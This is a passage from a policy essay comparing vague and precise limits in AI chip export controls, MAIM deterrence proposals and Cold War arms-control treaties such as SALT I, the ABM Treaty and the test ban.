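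Kreps writes about uncertainty over capabilities and intentions and doesn't discuss how treaties are worded, so her argument supports critics of vagueness only indirectly. But if she is right, the worst sort of agreement would slow AI down while leaving each side unsure what the other is doing. A vague compute limit with no exchange of information might do both.

### The trigger in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

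In 2025 researchers argued about a proposed form of deterrence in which misreading a limit could start a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state should hold back from an aggressive bid to dominate through superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by covertly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, attack data centres.

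Much of the criticism was about the trigger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that deterrence of this kind needs clear red lines that rivals can monitor and that states have communicated to each other. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argued that MAIM lacks them. Hendrycks had suggested drawing one at an "intelligence recursion", his term for thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis replied that this leaves very little time to react, and that nobody could say when it had begun, because AI will take over research gradually. A model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too.

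He also found the proposal circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. But until a state has inspections, it can't see whether its rival has crossed the line, so it can't easily threaten sabotage.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold worries about false alarms. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China is racing for superintelligence. Each side might also strike first because it expects the other to strike on suspicion. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. He repeats an earlier warning, made with two RAND colleagues, of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

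Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the rival is making a bid. Suppose also that analysts detect 80 per cent of real bids, and that in 10 per cent of years without a bid they wrongly report one. The chance of a correct alarm in any year is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 per cent, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5 per cent. About seven alarms in ten would therefore be false, and each would be a reason to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival's data centres.

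The threat could also fail for a simpler reason. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that some of them may not have heard of it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect an AI crisis to have "far less clarity about the geopolitical rules of engagement" than the Cuban Missile Crisis had.

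Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that tension over superintelligence will exist with or without MAIM, and that deterrence doesn't need precise lines set in advance. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Courts, too, regularly apply vague words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They would start with ambiguous lines and clarify them through continuing talks. If talks fail, the rival would learn from early, limited sabotage that it had gone too far. They also say that in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years, which would leave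 time to act.

The cyberattack example is a good one, but everyone can see a national blackout, and the victim responds after the harm is done. Under MAIM, a government has to judge what is happening inside a rival's data centre and act before there is any harm. "Reasonable" works in law because a judge decides what it means and both parties have to accept the ruling. A government can send a useful message through sabotage only if the target can tell which activity provoked it. Otherwise the sabotage looks like an ordinary attack. The talks that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would help with all of this by making the lines less vague.

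### Conduct just below an exact line

Defenders of vagueness usually reply that precise limits invite conduct just below them. Hendrycks and Khoja note that tax law is unusual in relying on precise rules rather than terms like "reasonable", and they consider it particularly fragile. Governments can exploit precise rules as taxpayers do. If the limit is 100,000 chips in a cluster, a determined government will build a cluster of 99,999 and then start a second one nearby. It may also invest in whatever the limit doesn't cover.

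Critics of vagueness can accept that states will build right up to an exact limit and still prefer one. If the limit is 100,000 chips, everyone expects a rival to build 99,999, so nobody takes it for cheating. If 99,999 is too many, the negotiators should have chosen a lower limit.

The repeated game gives a rough idea of when an exact limit is better than a vague one. Suppose the exact limit causes no false alarms, but skirting it cuts the yearly value of mutual compliance from 3 to 2.5. The deal is then worth 25 to each side. With a vague limit that nobody skirts, but that causes a false alarm in one year out of five, the deal is worth about 17. For the exact limit to be no better than this, skirting would have to cut the yearly value to about 1.7, which would destroy nearly two-thirds of what the two sides gain by cooperating. That could happen with AI if a government could get most of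 the forbidden capability from compute that the limit doesn't count, such as the extra computation a finished model uses to answer each question.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of an exact limit. Precise wording prevents false alarms about what the limit means, but a government may still miscount its rival's chips. Inspectors could count them accurately, but only if both governments agreed to admit people who might also learn military secrets.

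## The case that vagueness is leverage, and what it has won

Both arguments about stability assume that each side interprets the text for itself. With export licences, the government that issues them alone decides what a vague limit permits. It can use that power to get things it wants, and it may not much care whether the arrangement is stable.

Case-by-case review, for example, lets BIS change how many chips it licenses for China without amending a regulation or reopening an agreement. It can license 100,000 this year, 30,000 next year if relations worsen, and 200,000 the year after if they improve. Washington can demand money or Chinese concessions for each relaxation, and can do so again when the licences expire. It could probably get more in exchange for repealing the rule, but it could make that trade only once.

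Governments can bargain with exact rules too. Washington could ban every chip above a stated TPP, suspend the ban for a year in return for a concession, and threaten to bring it back. Its power would then come from its ability to reverse the rule, and vague wording would add nothing. But vague wording can also let a government favour one buyer over another, adjust the supply a little at a time, or punish a rival without announcing it.

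### When buyers look elsewhere

Suppose a Chinese company can get 10 units of value a year from imported chips or 7 from domestic ones. It has to choose one source because its engineers write software for one kind of chip. If the licences stop, a company that chose imports gets nothing that year. If the probability that licences continue is p, importing is worth 10p on average, so the company chooses domestic chips once p falls below 70 per cent.

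This also limits what Washington can charge. Say it takes a fee f in each year that it grants licences. The company will pay as long as

p × (10 − f) ≥ 7

so the highest fee it will accept is 10 − 7/p. If the company is certain of its licences, that is 3. At a p of 80 per cent it is only 1.25, and at 70 per cent it is zero. Washington's leverage comes from being able to stop the licences, but each time it reminds buyers of this, the licences are worth less to them.

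Domestic chips also improve, partly because companies buy them and report faults. Once domestic chips are worth 8, the company will import only if p is at least 80 per cent.

People who believe in leverage can reasonably reply that there may not be enough domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* cites a July 2025 estimate that Huawei's manufacturing partner would make only 200,000 Ascend 910B processors that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. A company whose realistic alternative is worth 2 will keep importing until p falls below 20 per cent.

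John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' select committee on China, proposed at the time that export rules allow only chips slightly better than those China could make in volume. That would limit how much the sales help China, but it would also leave Washington very little leverage. If the imported chip is worth 7.5 and the domestic one 7, the buyer chooses the domestic chip once p falls below about 93 per cent.

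### The H20, April to August 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after Washington banned its faster chips there in late 2023. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 would need a licence too, as would any chip that exchanged data with its memory or with other chips as fast as the H20 does, according to a filing by Nvidia (2025). The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later it added that the requirement would apply for "the indefinite future". The Commerce Department also restricted AMD's equivalent, the MI308, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. For the quarter, Nvidia (2025) recorded H20 sales of $4.6 billion and a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it no longer needed.

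In July, three months after restricting the chip sales indefinitely, the government reversed itself and began to issue licences for approved Chinese buyers. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell to them if the companies gave the government 15 per cent of the proceeds. A few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licences by then, but the company's revenue for the quarter that ended in July included no H20 sales to China, as Fortune (2025) reported.

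Washington gave up a restriction it had just described as indefinite, and the two companies were to give up part of their revenue. Beijing may have made a concession too, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the reversal was part of the negotiations over rare earths.

The leverage here came mostly from the government's ability to reverse its policy. The April limit was fairly exact, and it hurt because the government could impose it overnight by writing to one company. Openness mattered more for the 15 per cent, because Nvidia would have had no reason to pay for permission if the law had entitled it to export the H20. But that makes Nvidia, an American company, the clearest target of American leverage in this episode.

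Beijing's reaction fits the substitution example. By November 2025 it had banned China's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to roughly zero, from 95 per cent a few years earlier. American bans had caused much of that fall, so Beijing's response to uncertain licences explains at most part of it.

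### The H200 and the case-by-case rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government (JD Supra, 2026). He said the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips (Newsmax, *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses*, 2025). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for years that sales would make China dependent on American technology, while bans would force Chinese companies to innovate. Louis-Vincent Gave, head of the financial firm Gavekal, compared this to drug dealing, in which the seller wants to "hook" the customer and then have power over him (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

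Moolenaar thought Washington was getting too little in return for the chips. Press reports attributed Trump's decision to sell them partly to Huawei's progress. But Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick that Huawei had obtained the chip in question illegally, through shell companies, from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. He expected Huawei's next chip, which would depend on Chinese factories, to be worse (The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). If he was right, the domestic alternative was worth less than officials believed, and Washington could have demanded more.

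It is hard to establish what, if anything, Beijing gave in return. Two senior Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, asked the Commerce Department that month for the text of any agreement between the two governments.

The rule that put Trump's decision into effect is a good example of a partly defined limit. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. To qualify, an exporter has to certify several things:

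- Sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, so that people barred from using the chips can't do so remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment.

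The terms keep a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. BIS still decides which qualifying sales to approve, under a policy it calls "discretionary". It issued the rule without first inviting public comment, as the law allows, and could tighten it the same way.

Washington also imposed a tariff on chips in the same performance range, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes. The tariff gave Washington a way to collect its 25 per cent, because the H200s pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

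BIS used its discretion a great deal. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved 879,000, according to House records reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they asked for, while Alibaba got 75,000 chips out of roughly 950,000. The Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies doesn't explain the difference. Tencent had been on it since January 2025, whereas the Pentagon added Alibaba in February 2026, soon withdrew the listing, and restored it only in June, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

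BIS could not have treated Alibaba and Tencent so differently under a simple ban that Washington could switch on and off, so openness clearly made some difference here. It's much less clear that this gave Washington leverage over Beijing. Alibaba might have got 8 per cent of its request because of something Beijing did, because of something Alibaba did, or because it asked for six times as many chips as Tencent. If Beijing can't tell which, it doesn't know what to change to get more chips.

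### Two licences for one sale

An H200 also needed Beijing's permission to enter China. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that in December 2025 Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted, and considered admitting the chips only for companies that also bought Chinese ones. By 13 January, when news of the BIS rule broke, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

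Deliveries were slow to start. In May 2026 Beijing had still not formally approved any imports, although BIS had cleared more than ten Chinese buyers (MLex, *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay*, 2026). In mid-July Li reported that the group of licensed buyers was growing but had received almost no chips (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee the same month that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first Beijing-approved deliveries in August, under case-by-case Chinese import licences, but most of the chips that Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*,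 2026).

Both governments now had an open rule over the same sale, and either could stop it. If a buyer puts the chance of each government's permission at 80 per cent, and the decisions are independent, its chance of getting both is 64 per cent. In the substitution example, the buyer would import if it needed only one of these permissions, but it buys domestically because it needs both.

Sales picked up in the autumn. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason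 that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. Huang had resigned days earlier over his relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China.

Three days later Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China as it tried to build its own chips, The Straits Times reported. He expected no change in American policy, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. So BIS could still license the H200, but Nvidia had stopped selling it. Nvidia has since reinstated Huang at Trump's urging, and on 1 December Huang again told Congress that a complete ban would push China to build its own industry.

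Washington allowed access to a chip it had previously withheld in return for 25% of sales. Those sales were a modest $2.4 billion, which made its share $600 million. They were only about half of what Nvidia had earned from the weaker H20 in the quarter when Washington restricted it.

Bessent's explanation is also incomplete. Companies that apply to ship 3.4 million chips presumably expect to find buyers, and a lack of interest in China wouldn't explain why 600,000 chips piled up in Hong Kong. It looks as though Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than Beijing would let them have. In the example, the companies may value domestic chips at 7, but Beijing also counts the benefit of having its own chip industry. If that raises its valuation to 9, Beijing will want the companies to import only if p is above 90 per cent. At 11, it will prefer domestic chips even if the licences are guaranteed.

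Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes Beijing is in roughly this last position. He wrote in January 2026 that China would develop its own chip industry "one way or another", and that American chips would only give it a boost in the meantime. Huang thinks China would stay dependent if it could buy freely. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them. The H200 episode can't show who is right, because Washington never offered China a secure supply. A fair test would require several years of guaranteed sales, which would remove the threat of a cutoff that is supposed to provide the leverage.

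Still, the episode counts against the idea that open licensing gave Washington much power over Beijing. Washington could hardly threaten to withhold chips that Beijing was already turning away. Beijing seems to have gained more from its own discretion, letting in a limited number of chips at a time while keeping most of the market for Chinese suppliers.

### The affiliates rule and rare earths

Washington got a clearer concession from Beijing with a rule that was mostly precise. Foreign companies on the BIS Entity List need a licence to receive certain American goods, but they could avoid this by buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes are added together, so the rule covers a firm owned 30 per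 cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another. If they own 49 per cent between them, the rule doesn't automatically apply, even if they control the firm's board.

Some of its terms were vague. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chip makers' trade body, complained that BIS had told exporters to be wary of "significant minority ownership" without defining it, and had not explained which partnerships counted as joint ventures. The association expected the restrictions to reach thousands more companies, perhaps tens of thousands. It also warned that foreign manufacturers would replace American suppliers to avoid checking who owned their customers. If so, Washington would encourage substitution well beyond China.

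Beijing began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced his global tariffs. In October it announced much wider restrictions, which also covered technology in which Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1 per cent of the value. Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent import duty. On 30 October the two governments reached a truce at a summit in Busan, South Korea. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and in exchange Beijing suspended its rare-earth restrictions (Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026)).

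Each side gave up something it had announced only weeks before, so the exchange mostly returned both to where they had been in the summer. It was enough that the measures could be reversed. The vague parts of the affiliates rule played no obvious role, and precision may have helped, because each government could estimate how much harm the other's measure would do if it came back. Both measures will return on a known date unless somebody acts. The law firm Dechert stresses in *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) that BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule's text. BIS has also put off considering the public comments, so "significant minority ownership" remains undefined.

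China's licensing system leaves more open. Beijing has suspended its ban on supplying 16 American companies with goods that have both civilian and military uses, but exporters still have to apply for a licence, and the Commerce Ministry decides each application (Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026)). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund made a similar point about gallium, germanium and antimony, three minerals used in chips and weapons. Beijing has suspended its ban on selling them to the United States, but general licensing requirements and a ban on sales for American military use remain (Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). Beijing could therefore delay supplies to a particular company and still claim to respect the truce, which it could not do if it had suspended a ban that had no licensing requirement behind it.

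But American buyers can look for substitutes too. US officials have urged other large economies to find suppliers outside China, and a suspension with an end date gives companies time to stockpile. Beijing's leverage will probably shrink as other countries open mines and refineries, though that can take many years.

Both suspensions now run until 10 January 2027. Bessent announced the truce extension in September 2026, and the two governments put it into effect on 9 November. The separate suspension on gallium, germanium and antimony lasts until 27 January. In late November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and Beijing reserved the right to respond, so either government may soon have a reason to let its restrictions return.

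### When the interpreter is divided

American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. But Washington has now traded one export control, the affiliates rule, twice, so the officials may mean only the chip controls.

The same report shows a weakness in using interpretation as leverage. Bessent spent months pushing for tighter chip rules, which the Commerce Department issued in November 2026, just before Trump left for Asia. Lutnick, whose department writes these rules, had wanted a softer approach. Trump's wish for good relations with Xi also delayed them. Trump told reporters that there were "two different views", one of which was that "you don't want to insult China".

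A government that can relax or delay a rule without renegotiating it will face constant pressure to do so, from its own companies and from its rival. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. Beijing benefited from the delay to the November rules without having to offer anything in public. If an exact treaty had bound Washington, it could have told both Huang and Beijing that it was not free to relax or delay the rules.

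### Countries between the two powers

A country can also try to gain leverage by leaving its own position unclear. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have useful technology and close ties to both Washington and Beijing but can't impose rules on either. Tran argues that the opacity of AI makes these countries more valuable as trusted go-betweens, because nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers and the great powers can't verify each other's claims.

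South Korea delays and hedges between the United States and China because if it sided clearly with either, the other could punish it, and it would have trouble changing course later. It sent more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024, but depends on the United States for its security. When Washington tightened its controls in 2022 and 2023, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep bringing American equipment into their factories in China without a separate licence each time. Tran argues that both powers have to treat South Korea with some care because pressure from either might push it towards the other.

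Singapore works with Washington, Beijing and the European Union on separate projects without siding with any of them, and offers audits and certificates that all of them can accept. India tries to influence what the rules are about. When it hosted the 2023 G20 summit, it moved the discussion of AI from security towards economic development.

Of the three, only South Korea gains much from being unclear. In Tran's account, Singapore's influence depends on unusually clear procedures, and India's on proposing language that others adopt. Even South Korea's bargaining power may owe more to its factories, which Tran credits with over 60 per cent of the world's memory chips, than to doubt about whose side it is on. Washington could also revoke the waivers, and the Trump administration indicated in mid-2025 that it might. Singapore is also exposed to American decisions, since the American rules of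 November 2026 name it and four other countries as likely routes for diverted chips.

Tran doesn't claim that the governments in the three cases planned these strategies, or offer a complete causal theory. The paper gives a plausible account of why a middle power might avoid committing itself, but a country too important to lose would probably get concessions even if its loyalties were clear.

### Four disputed questions

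Past agreements can help to settle four disputes between the three views of vagueness. The first is whether undefined terms last longer than precise ones. The second is whether limits hold without verification, as they should if fear of crossing an unclear limit is enough to restrain governments. The third is whether companies and governments evade export rules that leave important terms open. If they do, the power to interpret a rule is worth less than it seems. The fourth is whether loose understandings between rivals change what either does, or only let both announce a success.

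## Do undefined terms last longer than precise ones?

In Moscow on 26 May 1972, American and Soviet negotiators finished an agreement in which they put a number on one vague word but failed to define another. Comparing what happened to the two words is a small test of whether leaving terms undefined helps agreements last.

### "Heavy" missiles in SALT I

The Interim Agreement, one half of the SALT I package, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for five years. Each side could replace old missiles with new ones, but could not convert a launcher for a light or older missile into one for a modern heavy missile. According to an official account published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the ban on conversion would stop Moscow replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9, then the largest in the Soviet arsenal.

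The agreement never defines "heavy". NTI's *SALT I*, which reproduces the text, includes a statement in which the American delegation regretted that the Soviet side would not accept a common definition. The United States would therefore count as heavy any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light one in service on either side. This didn't bind the Soviet Union, and it was also vague, because the Americans gave no figure for "significantly".

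The same word appeared in a promise not to make missile silos "significantly" larger, but in that case the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, stated that it meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and his Soviet counterpart confirmed this.

Moscow soon began testing the SS-19 to replace the SS-11, its main light missile. The SS-19 was far bigger and could carry roughly three times the payload, so it was heavy by the American definition. *Special SALT BriefNotes*, a set of American briefing notes from May 1972, had claimed "a freeze specifically on heavy missiles", and critics in Washington now asked what had happened to that freeze. The US government raised the SS-19 with Moscow in 1975 but did not call it a violation, since Moscow had never accepted the definition. A November 1975 paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library lists the meaning of "heavy" among the unresolved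 issues.

The two sides finally defined a "heavy" missile in SALT II in 1979. The text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, counts a missile as heavy if its launch weight or payload is greater than that of the heaviest light ICBM either side had deployed when they signed. That ICBM was the SS-19, which Moscow had built within the disputed range, and the negotiators drew the line just above it.

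The 1972 limit on silos also needed clarifying, because it left open exactly what the 15 per cent applied to. A silo that is 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper has 1.15³ = 1.52 times the volume, which leaves room for a much larger missile. SALT II limited the increase in volume to 32 per cent, which is about the increase from making a silo 15 per cent wider but no deeper.

The Interim Agreement ran its full five years, and both governments said they would go on observing it after it expired in 1977. Leaving the term undefined helped them sign, and the dispute over the SS-19 didn't end the agreement. But the clause failed to stop the larger missiles Washington had wanted it to prevent, and the missing definition favoured the side that built first. If two governments banned "highly capable" AI chips without setting a numerical threshold, the first to mass-produce a borderline chip might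 get the same advantage.

### "Develop, test, or deploy"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the other half of SALT I, limited each side to two missile-defence sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In Article V (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), each side also promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

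The trouble came from Agreed Statement D, a supplement on future defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If such systems appeared, specific limitations on them "would be subject to discussion" (Christian Science Monitor, *ABM Treaty excerpts*, 1985). This wording left unclear whether a government could test a laser weapon in orbit.

- On the narrow reading, no. The treaty covers anything designed to stop long-range missiles. It describes such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, but "currently" shows that the list isn't complete. So Article V bans testing lasers in space, and Statement D matters only for lasers at fixed sites on land.
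- On the broad reading, yes. The treaty covers only the kinds of equipment on the list, because otherwise nobody would have needed Statement D. A government can therefore develop and test lasers anywhere, and must talk to the other side only before deploying them.

Unlike "heavy", which was vague, this passage was ambiguous, though that hardly mattered for thirteen years. Then Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences that included weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser announced the broad reading on television. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* describes the reaction. The Soviet Union said SDI would violate the treaty, Smith complained that the new reading would gut it, and many European allies objected. Later that month Secretary of State George Shultz promised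 that the United States would keep to the narrow reading for now, while insisting the broad one was fully justified.

Reagan openly explained the motive. He said that as SDI progressed, his administration realised that the narrow reading could set the programme back (quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*).

A study by Republican Senate staff, in the CIA's *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, supported the broad reading. It claimed that Moscow had always considered itself free to develop and test such weapons, and had pressed the narrow reading on Washington only since March 1985. But if Washington defended the broad reading by insisting on literal wording, it would weaken its own charge that Moscow was building an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. An internal American paper published by the Office of the Historian warned that this charge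 depended on reading another agreed statement in the light of the whole treaty, while the Soviet defence relied on that statement's literal words.

Senators asked for the negotiating record to find out which reading the two sides had intended. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) reports that the administration resisted for months and at first expected senators to accept the new reading without seeing the record. Senators still disagreed after they saw it. Senator Pete Wilson spent six hours with the record and concluded that the negotiators had tried to get Moscow to agree to the narrow reading, failed, and then told the Senate they had succeeded, according to his speech quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, concluded that the narrow reading was right. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress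 Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reports that he relied heavily on what Richard Nixon's officials had told the Senate in 1972, and that both countries had in practice kept to the narrow reading for fifteen years.

In late 1987, Congress refused to fund tests that the narrow reading would forbid, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading. Moscow's protests mattered, but Congress did more to hold the American government to the text. China's legislature is very unlikely to hold Beijing to an agreement in this way.

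Meanwhile the Standing Consultative Commission dealt with narrower questions, such as which tests of air-defence equipment amounted to testing a missile defence. Its hardest problem was that the treaty limited defences against long-range missiles but not those against shorter-range ones, and drew no precise line between the two, as the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation* explains. In 1995 a Senate committee tried to write a purely American definition into a defence bill. *Analysis of 1995 Missile Defense Proposals in the Senate*, which Senator John Glenn submitted, warned that this would bypass the treaty's amendment procedure. Two years later the commission's members signed agreed statements on slower and faster interceptors and agreed to exchange information about their plans every year, according to the Acronym Institute. Clinton never submitted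 the statements to a hostile Senate, so they never took effect.

The ABM Treaty survived the dispute over its most ambiguous passage. It ended in 2002, after George W. Bush gave six months' notice, because he wanted to defend the whole country against missiles and one of the treaty's clearest passages banned a nationwide defence. The clear passages had also worked better while the treaty lasted. One required early-warning radars to stand on a country's edge and face outward. In 1989 Moscow admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar, deep inside Siberia, broke this rule, and agreed to dismantle it. By contrast, Washington gave up its broad reading of the ambiguous passage, which concerned lasers, only after the Democrats had taken back the White House.

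### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but defines neither term. American negotiators deliberately left out a definition because they thought it unnecessary and probably troublesome. Early in the talks, the United States wanted to exempt experiments that released nuclear energy equal to a few pounds of TNT, while Russia wanted a limit of about ten tons and France a few hundred tons. In 1995 France and the United States endorsed "zero yield", and the other nuclear powers followed.

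The words "zero yield" don't appear in the treaty, and the yield can't literally be zero, since some atoms in any lump of plutonium are always splitting. The United States reads the treaty as banning every experiment that starts a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. On that reading, it allows subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting such a reaction.

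The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force because 44 named countries must ratify it, and some of them, including the United States and China, have not. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. The nuclear powers that signed say they observe testing moratoriums, and each in effect decides what its own moratorium covers.

In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing its moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. State Department reports have since repeated the concern, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes, and Moscow denies it. If Russian scientists have set off tiny chain reactions, Moscow may be cheating or applying a looser standard that it thinks the text permits. Foreign seismometers can't pick up such experiments, so outsiders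 have argued about this for decades.

The accusations against China are different. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China denied it. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had recorded two very small seismic events on 22 June, 12 seconds apart, but could not identify the cause because they were too small.

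An explosion of several hundred tons would break the ban under any reading, so a definition would do little to settle the dispute with Beijing, which is about whether a test took place. It might help a lot with the dispute with Moscow. Without a definition, "on an equal basis" also has no clear meaning. If Washington believes that its rivals set off small explosions, it can claim to be matching them, and there is no agreed yield to match.

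The clear part of the ban has held up well, even though the treaty isn't in force. No country except North Korea has announced a nuclear test since 1998. This doesn't show that the ban's vague edge helped, because every government knows that an ordinary nuclear test breaks the ban. A numerical limit would not necessarily have prevented disputes about the edge either, since the exact 150-kiloton limit in the earlier Threshold Test Ban Treaty also led to years of accusations.

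### Arms sales to Taiwan

Defenders of undefined terms can cite the joint communiqué that Washington and Beijing issued in August 1982, which has survived for 44 years. In it, the United States said that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it "intends gradually to reduce" them, leading over time to "a final resolution". Beijing had pressed for an end date for the sales, but Washington refused to give one. The text contains no figure for the reductions either.

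Each side immediately gave its own interpretation of the agreement. Beijing announced that a "final resolution" meant a complete end to arms sales to Taiwan. Reagan wrote in a private memorandum that any reduction depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, and that the arms Taiwan received would depend on the threat from China. He also assured Taiwan that he had set no date for ending the sales. Both governments therefore knowingly left the term ambiguous, and each had a fair idea of how the other would later interpret it.

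Washington first raised the starting point to allow for inflation, then reduced its yearly sales figure slightly for the rest of the decade. American companies also helped Taiwan design its own fighter aircraft, since the communiqué mentions arms sales but not technology. Then in September 1992 George H. W. Bush, campaigning for re-election in Texas, where the F-16's makers had been laying off workers, approved the sale of 150 F-16s for about $6 billion. Washington argued that Taiwan's old aircraft needed replacing and that China had just bought modern fighters from Russia. Beijing called the sale a serious breach and stopped attending talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on arms sales to the Middle East. But it didn't renounce the communiqué, which it still cites whenever Washington announces a sale. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced sales worth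 about $11 billion, among the largest ever.

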